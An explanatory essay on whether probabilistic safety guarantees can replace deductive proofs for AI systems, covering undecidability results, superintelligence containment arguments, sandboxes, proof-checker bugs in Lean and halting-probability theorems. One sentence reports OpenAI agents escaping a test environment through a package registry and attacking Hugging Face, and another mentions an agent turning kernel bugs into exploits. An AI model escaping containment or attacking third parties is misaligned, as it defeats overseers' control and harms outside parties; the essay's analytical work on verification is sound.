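# Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for AI Where Deductive Proof Fails

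## What a proof of safety claims and what a probability of safety claims

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a justified statement about what the system will not do. Engineers can try to prove that a harmful action never occurs, or they can argue that its probability is below some small number. Theorems from logic and the theory of computation limit what anyone can prove about programs in general. In their 2021 survey of impossibility results in AI, Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy conclude that these limits rule out complete guarantees but not probabilistic ones. Whether they are right depends on what the probability refers to and on the evidence for it.

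### Two claims about one agent

Suppose a developer has tested a coding agent, a language-model-based program that writes and runs software with little supervision. In 10,000 test tasks, the agent never took a forbidden action, such as deleting a file outside its project folder. The developer now plans to give it one million real tasks and wants to tell customers about the risk. The developer could claim that the agent will never take a forbidden action or, more modestly, that the probability that it will is below some stated value p.

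"It never will" covers every task that a customer might set and every step that the agent might take, so a single violation refutes the claim. The 10,000 clean tests do not establish it, since the agent may still fail on the next task. Only a proof would, and a proof needs a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must never do. "Do no damage" is too vague. "Never delete or overwrite a file outside the project folder" is more precise, though someone still has to decide whether it covers a script that the agent writes today and a customer runs next week.

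A deductive guarantee is a proof, from stated axioms and a model of the system, that the system never violates the specification. Such proofs are easy for very simple programs. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which a person can verify from its source code. For the coding agent, the model would have to include the agent, the operating system and every service the agent can reach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this part the world model and adds a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification relative to that model. If the model omits a synchronisation service that copies deletions from the project folder to a backup elsewhere, the customer can lose the backup even though the proof is valid.

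A probability of safety is meaningful only if the claim states whether it applies to one task or to many. The failure rate is the probability that one randomly drawn task produces a violation, but customers may care more about the chance of at least one violation in a million tasks. If the failure rate is one in a million and the tasks are independent, that chance is about 63 per cent.

A probabilistic guarantee is a justified upper bound on the probability of a violation, under stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound bound as a high-assurance guarantee, alongside formal proof. Where neither is available, they also accept an estimate of such a bound, provided that it converges as the verifier uses more computation. Their simplest example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below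 one in a million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same conditions. They note that those conditions could change, since human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

The step from the miles driven to the miles still ahead is induction, that is, inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, which the evidence supports but does not entail. (Mathematical induction, in spite of its name, is a deductive method.)

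Claims that a failure will never happen and claims that its probability is below p can both combine deduction with induction. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a standard tool of safety engineering that derives the failure rate of a whole system from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose that two detectors watch the coding agent's commands, that each misses at most one dangerous command in a thousand, and that their misses are independent. Together they miss at most one in a million. The multiplication is deductive, but the evidence for the two rates and for independence usually comes from observation. A proof about the coding agent also relies on experience, which supports the belief that the real operating system behaves like the modelled one. A probabilistic guarantee, in turn, can contain a great deal of theory. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the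 bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

For advanced AI, such numbers are still mostly an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists programmes that aim for systems guaranteed to meet their specification, either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), compares the hoped-for bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier systems. It also includes proofs about the containment around a model. For the coding agent, this would mean proving that the surrounding software refuses every deletion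 outside the folder, whatever the agent attempts, which is a far narrower claim than that the agent behaves well. Without such a result, the developer has a test record, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

### Where the probability comes from

"Probability of a violation" can mean the chance of a violation on a randomly drawn task, the chance over a checking procedure's random choices, or a person's degree of belief that a violation will occur. A theorem about one of these quantities need not hold for the others.

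The random draw of tasks is enough to give even a deterministic agent a probability of failure. Suppose the agent always takes the same actions on the same input, and would violate the specification on exactly 30 of the million tasks. A task picked at random from the million then produces a violation with probability 30 in a million. This failure rate depends on both the agent and the mix of tasks, so if customers send more of the kinds of tasks that cause violations, the rate rises even though the agent's code hasn't changed.

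Theorists also put a distribution over programs instead of tasks. They consider a program drawn at random from all programs of a given size, and ask how often a question that cannot be answered in general is easy to answer for that program. Such a result describes most programs, so it helps the owner of a particular agent only if there is reason to treat that agent as a typical draw, and developers do not choose their programs at random.

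Coin flips inside the checking procedure work differently. The classic case is the probabilistic proof that Michael Rabin introduced in the 1970s, which tests whether a large number is prime. In each round, the procedure picks another number at random and uses it in a calculation. A prime always passes, but a number that is not prime passes each round with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing all twenty of twenty rounds is less than one in a million. This bound holds for every number, even one chosen by an adversary, because all the randomness comes from the checker's own coin flips.

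The developer of the coding agent cannot borrow this idea, because the million real tasks do not exist yet. They will come later from customers, and the developer has to assume that they will resemble the 10,000 test tasks. If the real tasks already existed as a list, the developer could choose the test tasks from it at random and draw conclusions about the rest without that assumption. Random selection would make a badly unrepresentative sample improbable, and the developer could calculate how improbable.

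The remaining use of probability concerns facts that involve no chance. A deterministic agent's code and input determine whether it will delete a forbidden file on a particular task, even if nobody has worked out the answer. Uncertainty about statements whose truth is already fixed by logic is called logical uncertainty. Here, a probability measures how strongly a person should expect the agent to delete the file, given what they know.

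Proofs are also uncertain in this way. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, observes that someone has to check a proof, someone has to check the checker, and so on without end, so further checking raises the probability of correctness but never to 100 per cent. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. He also reports the opinion that Rabin's proofs are essentially the same as ordinary ones, since readers believe both with some probability of error. For a safety claim, though, they differ considerably, because anyone can compute the probability of error in Rabin's procedure from the number of rounds, while the chance that a long proof contains an undetected mistake is a judgement based on experience with other proofs, and two competent readers may well estimate it differently.

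Such judgements should change with the evidence, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Suppose a reviewer thinks a program is equally likely to have no fault or to have a fault that shows in half of all runs. The reviewer's prior for "no fault", the degree of belief before seeing the evidence, is 1/2. The program then completes one clean run, which is certain if it has no fault and has probability 1/2 if it has the fault. The posterior, the degree of belief after taking the run into account, is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3. A reviewer with a lower prior would reach a lower posterior after the same run.

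Many statisticians avoid priors and instead report a confidence level, which is the share of repeated experiments in which a method's bound would hold. If a hundred laboratories each tested their own system and announced a bound at the 95 per cent level, about 95 of the bounds should be true. This does not mean that any particular bound is 95 per cent likely to be true. A person still needs a prior to turn the method's reliability into a degree of belief about one system.

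### The survey's thesis and its one citation

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility theorems they collect into five categories by mechanism. Deductive impossibilities derive from Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof and computation. Inductive impossibilities limit what a finite set of observations can establish about unobserved cases. Indistinguishability arises when different facts produce the same observations. For example, an observer often cannot tell from a person's choices alone whether they reflect unusual preferences or mistakes. Tradeoffs arise when desirable properties cannot all hold together, as with the conditions for a fair voting rule in Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Intractability covers problems that a computer could solve in principle but only with an infeasible amount of time or memory.

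According to the survey, the deductive results do the most damage to AI safety because they rule out perfect guarantees. It adds that, apart from these logical limits, AI systems act in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. The forgotten synchronisation service is a small example. That leaves testing, analysis and frequent auditing, which are all inductive. The survey describes the impossibilities for these methods as "a lot less strict", although the methods cannot give complete certainty either. It also suggests building limits into systems so that guarantees hold under measurable conditions. But induction is one of the survey's own five categories of impossibility, so the methods it recommends have impossibility theorems too, and it offers only a few sentences to show that these are milder.

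Brcic and Yampolskiy cite one result for the weakening itself, from David Wolpert's theory of inference devices. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) defines an inference device as anything that can be set up to consider a yes-or-no question about the world and then gives an answer. Observation, prediction, memory and control all fit the definition. He proves that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to answer correctly about each other if each can take any set-up whatever the set-up of the other. Suppose Bob must answer whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice must answer whether Bob is not answering yes. Bob is right only if their answers agree, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

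Wolpert then puts a probability distribution over the possible histories of the universe and measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. He constructs a case with sixteen possible histories in which both devices can come arbitrarily close to 1. The pair of questions that produces the contradiction between Bob and Alice can still come up, and one of the two is then wrong, but the distribution makes that pair rare. If the set-ups of the devices are statistically independent, their accuracies are again strictly limited. With two equally likely set-ups for each device, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4, which allows, for example, 1/2 each.

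Some guarantees that hold for error-free devices also fail once errors are possible. In Wolpert's exact theory, if one device can emulate another that answers some question without error, the emulator can answer it without error too. Once errors are possible, the original device's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the emulator's is 0, because the emulation can select exactly the histories in which the original does badly. A developer runs a similar risk when using a component with a nearly perfect record under new conditions.

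This is weak support for a general thesis. Wolpert proves that some distribution weakens one particular impossibility, and his result is about what devices can know about one another, not about software that causes harm. Each theorem that matters for the coding agent would have to be checked separately, and whether it weakens in the same way will depend on which of the three kinds of probability is used.

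Even if the thesis holds, it leaves open how small the probability p has to be. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask in their conclusion, "How much testing is enough?", and compare the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite stake outweighs any finite odds. The comparison does not help their case. A developer who risks some deleted files can weigh that loss against p, but no p above zero is small enough for someone who fears the loss of everything and sets no finite value on it. Yampolskiy comes close to that position in *On Controllability of AI*, where he writes that the best one can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that this is not sufficient where the existence of humanity is at stake. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the sentence. He therefore seems to regard the attainable kind of guarantee as inadequate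 for the systems that worry him most.

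## What the impossibility theorems rule out

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. The proof needs little more than a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. The developer of the coding agent therefore cannot avoid probabilities by relying on such a checker to vet each program the agent writes before running it.

### From halting to harm

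The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose an algorithm D could do this correctly for every program and input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text as input, uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if D outputs "halts" and halts if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong in both cases, so the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm solves it correctly for every program and input.

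The same limit applies to safety. For any program M, we can write a second program, W, that runs M in a simulation that cannot touch the real file system, then deletes a file outside the project folder if the simulation finishes. The deletion violates the specification, and W does nothing else forbidden, so W is safe exactly when M never halts.

A checker that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would sort W correctly, and its result for W would show whether M halts. An algorithm can build W from any M, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, the checker cannot exist.

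Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this construction with a second instruction called HarmHumans. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, state that it assumes two conditions, that at least one program can violate the specification and that running a simulation first neither causes a violation nor prevents the later one. The coding agent's rule about files meets both conditions. A rule that covered only the first hour of running would fail the second, because a long simulation could delay the deletion past the hour.

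Even a short, readable program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. They know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of realistic length.

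### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call the theorem an ideal tool for finding limits on deduction in AI, within its assumptions.

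Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, which leaves out many safety rules. Two programs can compute the same function even though only one of them deletes a file while running, so the theorem does not cover a rule against deleting files. Kang and Kim therefore derive their result directly from the halting problem.

The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text. Alfonseca and colleagues describe it as covering any property that some programs have and others lack, which is too broad, because we can decide whether a program has more than a hundred lines by counting them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) correctly excludes such properties but adds that safety concerns what a system does and not its source code. The text can still be enough to establish safety.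 A program that contains no instruction that deletes files, and no means of loading or creating one, will never delete a file, and a simple search of the text shows this. Such a search would also reject many harmless programs that contain the instruction but never execute it.

### Why violations are easier to confirm than safety

The claim "this program never deletes a forbidden file" is universal because it covers every input and every step. Its negation, that the program deletes such a file at some step on some input, is existential. If a computer can check each case, logicians call the universal claim Π₁ and the existential claim Σ₁.

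One case is enough to establish an existential claim, so anyone who knows the input and the number of steps can confirm that a program is unsafe by rerunning it and watching the deletion happen. A search that tries more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find a violation in every unsafe program. For a safe program the search never ends, and an observer can never tell from watching it that it will not end. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five working states, discovered in 1989, that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. After 47 million steps, an observer would have had no sign that it was about to stop.

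No other kind of evidence can eventually confirm every safe program without ever confirming an unsafe one. If such evidence existed, a computer could alternate between searching for it and searching for a violation. One of the two searches would succeed for each program, so together they would sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which no algorithm can do.

Pérez-Acle shows that some rules are harder to check than prohibitions, because no procedure confirms every compliant program and none confirms every violation. One of his examples is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. Another is responsiveness, which requires that every request eventually get an answer. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow, and a thousand prompt answers do not guarantee that the next request will be answered.

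He also constructs, for any given checker, a safe program that it fails to approve. Suppose the checker never approves an unsafe program, and approves a program only when it finds a certificate (a finite piece of evidence). The new program searches for a certificate of its own safety that this checker would accept, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker could approve an unsafe program, which contradicts the assumption. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe but unapproved. Its text is longer than the checker's by only a fixed amount. If a developer adds a rule to cover this program, the new checker misses another program built in the same way.

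### Containment and self-improvement

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting argument to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They call the machine containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one way of harming people in finite time. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

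A system does not have to be superintelligent to satisfy the assumption of generality. A coding agent that runs whatever script a customer supplies also satisfies it. Even though the agent's own code is fixed, no algorithm can predict, for every script, whether the session will end in a forbidden deletion.

Their definition of containment is more questionable because it requires the strategy to let every harmless run proceed. The theorem doesn't cover a strategy that also stops some harmless runs. Nor does it cover a sandbox, which makes no prediction and blocks a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox only blocks what passes through it, so the developer needs to know that every path to the outside passes through the sandbox. This is again a universal claim, but it is about the sandbox, which the developer designed, and a person can list and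 check the paths if there are few of them.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program that rewrites itself keeps its status as safe or unsafe. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the function that the original computes, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

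He then infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be. This does not follow, as his own illustration shows. There, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers on a single input only. The successor of a safe program is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. (Gumbau Mezquita has since revised and renamed the paper, and this objection concerns the version named here.)

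A simpler argument does support the worry behind the inference. A harmless program can carry a description of some program M in its code and be set to replace itself, at its next update, with the program W from above, which simulates M and then deletes a file. The current version is safe whatever M is, but the next version is safe only if M never halts. An algorithm that predicted the effect of every such update would solve the halting problem.

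A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing, so Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion that it cannot is too strong. For example, a program might alternate forever between adding one and adding two to its input, and it is still easy to prove that the program deletes nothing.

### Adding a good guesser or a coin

Many AI systems combine a statistical model that proposes answers with a checker that verifies them. In mathematics, a language model writes candidate proofs and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. In security testing, a model proposes attacks and the tester runs them. One could hope that training the model well enough would let the combination decide questions that a checker alone cannot.

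Kang and Kim prove that combining a model with a checker cannot correctly answer every case of an undecidable question. Their system checks the model's candidates one by one, answers "yes" as soon as one passes, and answers "no" when it has used up its budget of attempts. Its "yes" answers are always correct, but it wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases. The proof assumes only that the question is undecidable and that a computer can calculate the candidates and the budget.

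The proof is by contradiction. If the system made only finitely many such mistakes, someone could list them in a table and add an instruction to answer "yes" for every case in it. The corrected system would always be right, so the question would be decidable after all. The argument does not depend on how the model chooses its candidates, so it applies equally to a model trained on every attack ever recorded and to one that tries the possibilities in alphabetical order. A better model finds more violations within the same budget, but reaching the end of the budget without finding one still does not prove that none exist.

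Randomness inside the checker fails for another reason. Suppose a checker flips coins and gives the correct verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program. Pérez-Acle shows how to turn it into a checker without coins. A computer simulates the checker on all possible sequences of one flip, then two flips, and so on, tracking the share of sequences that lead to each verdict. The correct verdict's share eventually exceeds one half, and the wrong verdict's share never does because its total probability is at most 1/3. The first verdict to exceed one half is therefore always correct. Since no checker without coins can decide the question, a checker that flips coins cannot decide it either.

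Rabin's primality test doesn't conflict with this result, because primality was already decidable and the coin flips only save time. For Brcic and Yampolskiy's thesis, this means that adding uncertainty does not always help. If the probability is over the checker's coin flips and the program is arbitrary, the deductive limit still applies.

### Time limits and finite machines

In practice agents run under time limits, so the developer could settle for the rule that a program takes no forbidden action within an hour. This is decidable, since one can run the program in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster. For any checker, an adversary can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves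 the program enough time to act within the hour is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take about the whole hour on that program, up to a constant factor that depends on the checker. A faster one must make mistakes or sometimes give no verdict.

A common objection is that the halting problem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, while real computers are finite. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If a program runs for 2^m steps without a violation and receives no new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. A finite check can therefore determine whether the program is safe, and Kang and Kim concede that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real machines.

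The check is infeasible in practice. A single kilobyte of memory, about 8,000 bits, allows more than 10^2,400 states. No shortcut works for all programs. Pérez-Acle argues that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. In the survey's classification, finite memory moves the problem from the deduction category to the intractability category.

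These bounds apply to checkers that must be right about every program, but a particular program can have an enormous number of states and still be easy to verify. For example, if a program has no means of deleting anything, we can know that it won't without checking each state.

Gumbau Mezquita also replies to the finiteness objection with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a developer can certify a system on one fixed piece of hardware but not across all possible hardware, and that a self-modifying system needs a certificate that covers all possible hardware. That seems right only for a system that can acquire more hardware without a known limit, such as an agent that can rent servers. If the memory is fixed, code that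 the system rewrites is part of the machine's state, so the finite check already covers it.

### Proving particular programs safe

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they do not show that any particular program resists proof. For any given program, one of two trivial algorithms, "always print yes" or "always print no", answers correctly. The difficulty is knowing which one, and a proof can show this.

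The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Suppose the coding agent can delete files only through a small gateway program, which keeps a queue of files to delete. The invariant is that every file in the queue is inside the project folder. The queue starts empty, so the invariant holds at the start. The only instruction that adds a file to the queue first checks that the file is in the project folder, so every step preserves the invariant. The only instruction that deletes a file takes it from the queue, so the gateway never deletes anything outside the folder. By induction on the number of steps, this covers every run on every input, however long. A person can check the proof by reading these three short arguments, without running the code.

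Kang and Kim cite two examples from 2009, the operating-system kernel seL4 and a compiler that Xavier Leroy verified. They recommend building the software around an AI agent in the same way, so that a proof of its safety exists before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

Any fixed, trustworthy theory will fail to prove some safe programs safe. Otherwise, a computer could confirm every safe program by generating all the theory's proofs one after another, and no computer can confirm every safe program. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Engineers can tolerate this limit because they can often choose another design when they cannot prove one safe.

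Pérez-Acle observes that a checker does not have to classify every program, as long as it approves all the programs it must approve and none that are forbidden. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, admits only those small extension programs that it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof, and the recipient only has to check it. Both methods reject some harmless programs.

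In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment, which they treat as a property of a model's outputs given its inputs, is undecidable for arbitrary models. They therefore propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations proven to be aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state in finite time.

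The second requirement contributes less than the paper's title suggests. Pérez-Acle describes a program that halts on every input but is still hard to judge. Given a number n, it simulates a program M for n steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether it ever returns 1 requires solving the halting problem for M. Halting makes exact checking possible only if the inputs are also limited, and even then the check can take far too long.

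The proven operations matter more, but they need properties that still hold when the operations are combined. One operation might free disk space by deleting any file that has a backup, and another might delete backups more than a month old. Each is harmless alone, but together they can delete both the file and its backup. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs for a different reason. They think a machine needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or poverty. That is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and no theorem supports it.

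### What a finished proof assumes

Some programs have proofs, so the survey goes too far in claiming that the deductive theorems rule out complete guarantees. A better argument against complete guarantees is that every proof depends on conditions it does not establish. Kang and Kim name four such conditions: an adequate specification, a model that matches the deployed system, a consistent theory and a sound checker.

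The specification has to express what people mean by safety. An agent that provably satisfies "Never delete a file outside the project folder" can still overwrite such a file with zeros, and the customer loses the contents.

The proof's model has to match the deployed system. In the gateway example, the proof treats a file as inside the project folder if its path begins there. On a real computer, part of that path may be a link to a folder outside the project, and the gateway will then delete outside files that the model treats as inside. The forgotten synchronisation service was the same kind of mismatch. So was the package registry that OpenAI's agents used to leave a test environment in July 2026 before they attacked the company Hugging Face.

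The theory in which the proof is written must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. If the theory is consistent, any universal safety claim it proves is true of the model. Suppose the theory proved a program safe, but a violation occurred after some number of steps. A computer could reproduce that run, and any theory with basic arithmetic could prove that the run contains a violation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, so it would be inconsistent.

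Gödel showed that a consistent theory of the relevant strength cannot prove its own consistency, so its consistency always remains an assumption. Kang and Kim still think a proof is worth having on these terms, and they have a point. A proof lets the developer rely on the consistency of a theory that all the other proofs share and that logicians have studied for about a century, instead of on a new and untested universal claim for each new program.

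Finally, the checker must be sound, so that it accepts only valid proofs. In 2026 this assumption failed several times for Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, in which a component called the kernel checks the proofs. In July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, including that any given program is safe. According to the release notes, the practical danger was small. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

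Another bug came to light a few days later, according to an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid and relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

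Such mistakes are a reason to check important proofs with more than one program, ideally written by different people. Having a checker verify itself is no substitute because, as Yampolskiy notes, an error could lead it to confirm its own correctness. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe a kernel bug that an OpenAI agent turned into two different exploits, and nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, caught both. But they also describe another kernel bug that let through a bogus proof, which nanoda accepted too. The two checkers evidently share some mistakes, so multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would understate the risk that a proof both accept is wrong.

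## How a probability distribution over programs weakens undecidability

No checker is right about every program, but a checker can be right about almost every program if the programs are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. For one common kind of idealised computer, a fast procedure decides the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the programs grow. This is of limited use to the developer of the coding agent, because the programs the procedure decides are not ones anybody would want to run.

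### Programs that fall off the tape

The result concerns Turing machines, the idealised computers of Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine has n internal states, a tape divided into cells that each contain a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, the program specifies which symbol to write, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next, either one of the n states or a halt state that ends the computation. There are 2n combinations and 4(n + 1) possible instructions for each, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states.

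Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, measure how common a property is by its asymptotic density, the limit, as n grows, of the share of n-state programs that have it. A set of density one can still have infinitely many exceptions, as long as their share tends to zero. The programs are for Turing machines whose tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. If the head tries to move left from the leftmost cell, it falls off, and the computation stops without reaching the halt state.

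The procedure starts the program on a tape full of 0s and runs it for at most n steps. If the program halts or falls off the tape before it enters any state twice, that outcome determines whether it counts as halting. If a state repeats first, the procedure gives no answer.

To show that such repeats are rare, Hamkins and Miasnikov compare the head's movement to a random walk, in which each step goes left or right with equal probability. When a program enters a state for the first time, it has not yet used the instructions for that state, so of all the programs that agree up to this point, exactly half move left next and half move right. If n is large, almost all programs keep entering new states for the first k steps, because the next state is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 possibilities and the program has visited only a few of them.

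George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a line eventually reaches every position with probability one, including the position just past the left end of the tape. Half of all programs fall off on their first step. For large n, about five in eight do so within three steps and about 92 per cent within a hundred. We can therefore choose k so that the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps, and then n large enough that hardly any program repeats a state in that time. The procedure then decides almost all n-state programs, nearly always with the answer "does not halt". Programs that halt have density zero.

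The proof requires a tape with a left end that the head can fall off. It fails for the two-way infinite tape used in many textbooks, and also if the machine carries on after trying to move past the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory and leave open whether the theorem holds for every type of Turing machine. For all types, they can show only that a fast procedure decides halting for a set of density 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. This set consists of the programs with no instruction leading to the halt state, which can be identified by reading the program's text, as with the search for a delete instruction. Each of the 2n instructions avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), and (n/(n + 1))^(2n) tends to 1/e² as n grows.

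A more serious limitation is that the typical program is trivial. Hamkins and Miasnikov compare it to a C++ program with a syntax error. If we counted texts with syntax errors as programs that compute nothing, almost every program would compute nothing, and every interesting program would belong to a set of density zero. Their own procedure has a similar limitation, because it gives no verdict on programs that keep returning to the same states. The coding agent writes such programs all the time, for example to check the even numbers one after another or to go through a folder file by file.

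### How fast the exceptions disappear

A density of one also does not show how large programs must be before exceptions become rare. A program with n states typically repeats a state after about √n steps, for the same reason that a few dozen people usually include two with the same birthday. A random walk stays on the tape for k steps with probability about 0.8/√k. Together, these estimates imply that the procedure fails to decide roughly 0.8/n^(1/4) of programs with n states. This share is between 2 and 3 per cent for programs with a million states, and it falls to one in a million only for programs with more than 10^23 states.

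Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that there is a limit to how far a better procedure could reduce the exceptions. Halting remains undecidable on any set of programs whose density approaches 1 exponentially fast, such as a set that omits less than 2^-n of the n-state programs. His result does not depend on the type of Turing machine.

Suppose an algorithm decided halting for all n-state programs except a fraction of at most 2^-n. It would solve the halting problem, because every program has many larger copies. Take a program M with five states and therefore ten instructions. We can keep these instructions, add more states, and fill in the instructions for the new states in any way we like. M never enters the new states, so the larger program halts exactly when M does. Such copies make up 1/(4(n + 1))^10 of all n-state programs. For n = 100, this is about one in 10^26, much more than 2^-100,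 which is about one in 10^30. The exceptions therefore cannot include all the copies, and the algorithm would give a correct verdict on at least one of them. By trying larger and larger copies, we could find out whether M halts. The same works for a program M of any size, once n is large enough.

In some programming languages, the same argument rules out even the weaker result of Hamkins and Miasnikov. Perl, for example, ignores any text after an end marker. If a program M and the marker together take up m bits, then one in 2^m longer texts begins with them and behaves exactly like M. This share does not shrink as the texts get longer, so every set of density one contains copies of every program. Therefore, no algorithm that never gives a wrong answer can decide halting on a set of density one in such a language. Whether halting is decidable for almost all programs depends on how we write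 programs down, which is unrelated to how dangerous they are.

### A time after which halting is improbable

Another way to use probability is to run a program and become more confident, the longer it runs, that it will never halt. Calude and Stay prove in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that for any whole number k one can compute a time T such that a program still running at T will eventually halt with probability below 2^-k. For k = 20, the probability is less than one in a million. The coding agent's developer could apply this to the program from the previous section that simulates M and then deletes a file. If M were still running at time T, the deletion would seem very improbable.

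The bound comes from a distribution over run times that Calude and Stay assume in advance. They draw a program at random from all programs of N bits and, separately, draw a time. No distribution makes all whole numbers equally likely, so they must choose one in which late times are rare. They require only that a computer can calculate how quickly the probability of late times shrinks. T is then a time for which the probability of drawing a later one is less than 2^-k.

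Their main example numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Time i receives the weight 2^-i divided by the number of steps that program i takes to halt, or zero if it never halts. The weights are then divided by their sum so that they add up to one. A computer can calculate this sum to any accuracy, because a program that has run for a very long time can contribute almost nothing, whether or not it halts. T only has to exceed k by a constant that depends on the sum. If the sum were 1/8, the constant would be 3, and a program of any length that was still running after 24 steps would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever halting.

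That cannot be a sensible judgement about a given program. The five-state machine from the previous section runs for more than 47 million steps before halting. The theorem is correct, but its probability applies to a time drawn from the assumed distribution, which Calude and Stay acknowledge may be unrelated to how long programs really run.

Choosing a better distribution cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose that for every N we could compute a time after which fewer than one in 2^(N+1) of the N-bit programs ever halted. There are only 2^N such programs, so none would halt after that time. We could then decide whether any program halts by running it until that time, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs. So no bound that we can compute for every N and every k can describe the true frequencies.

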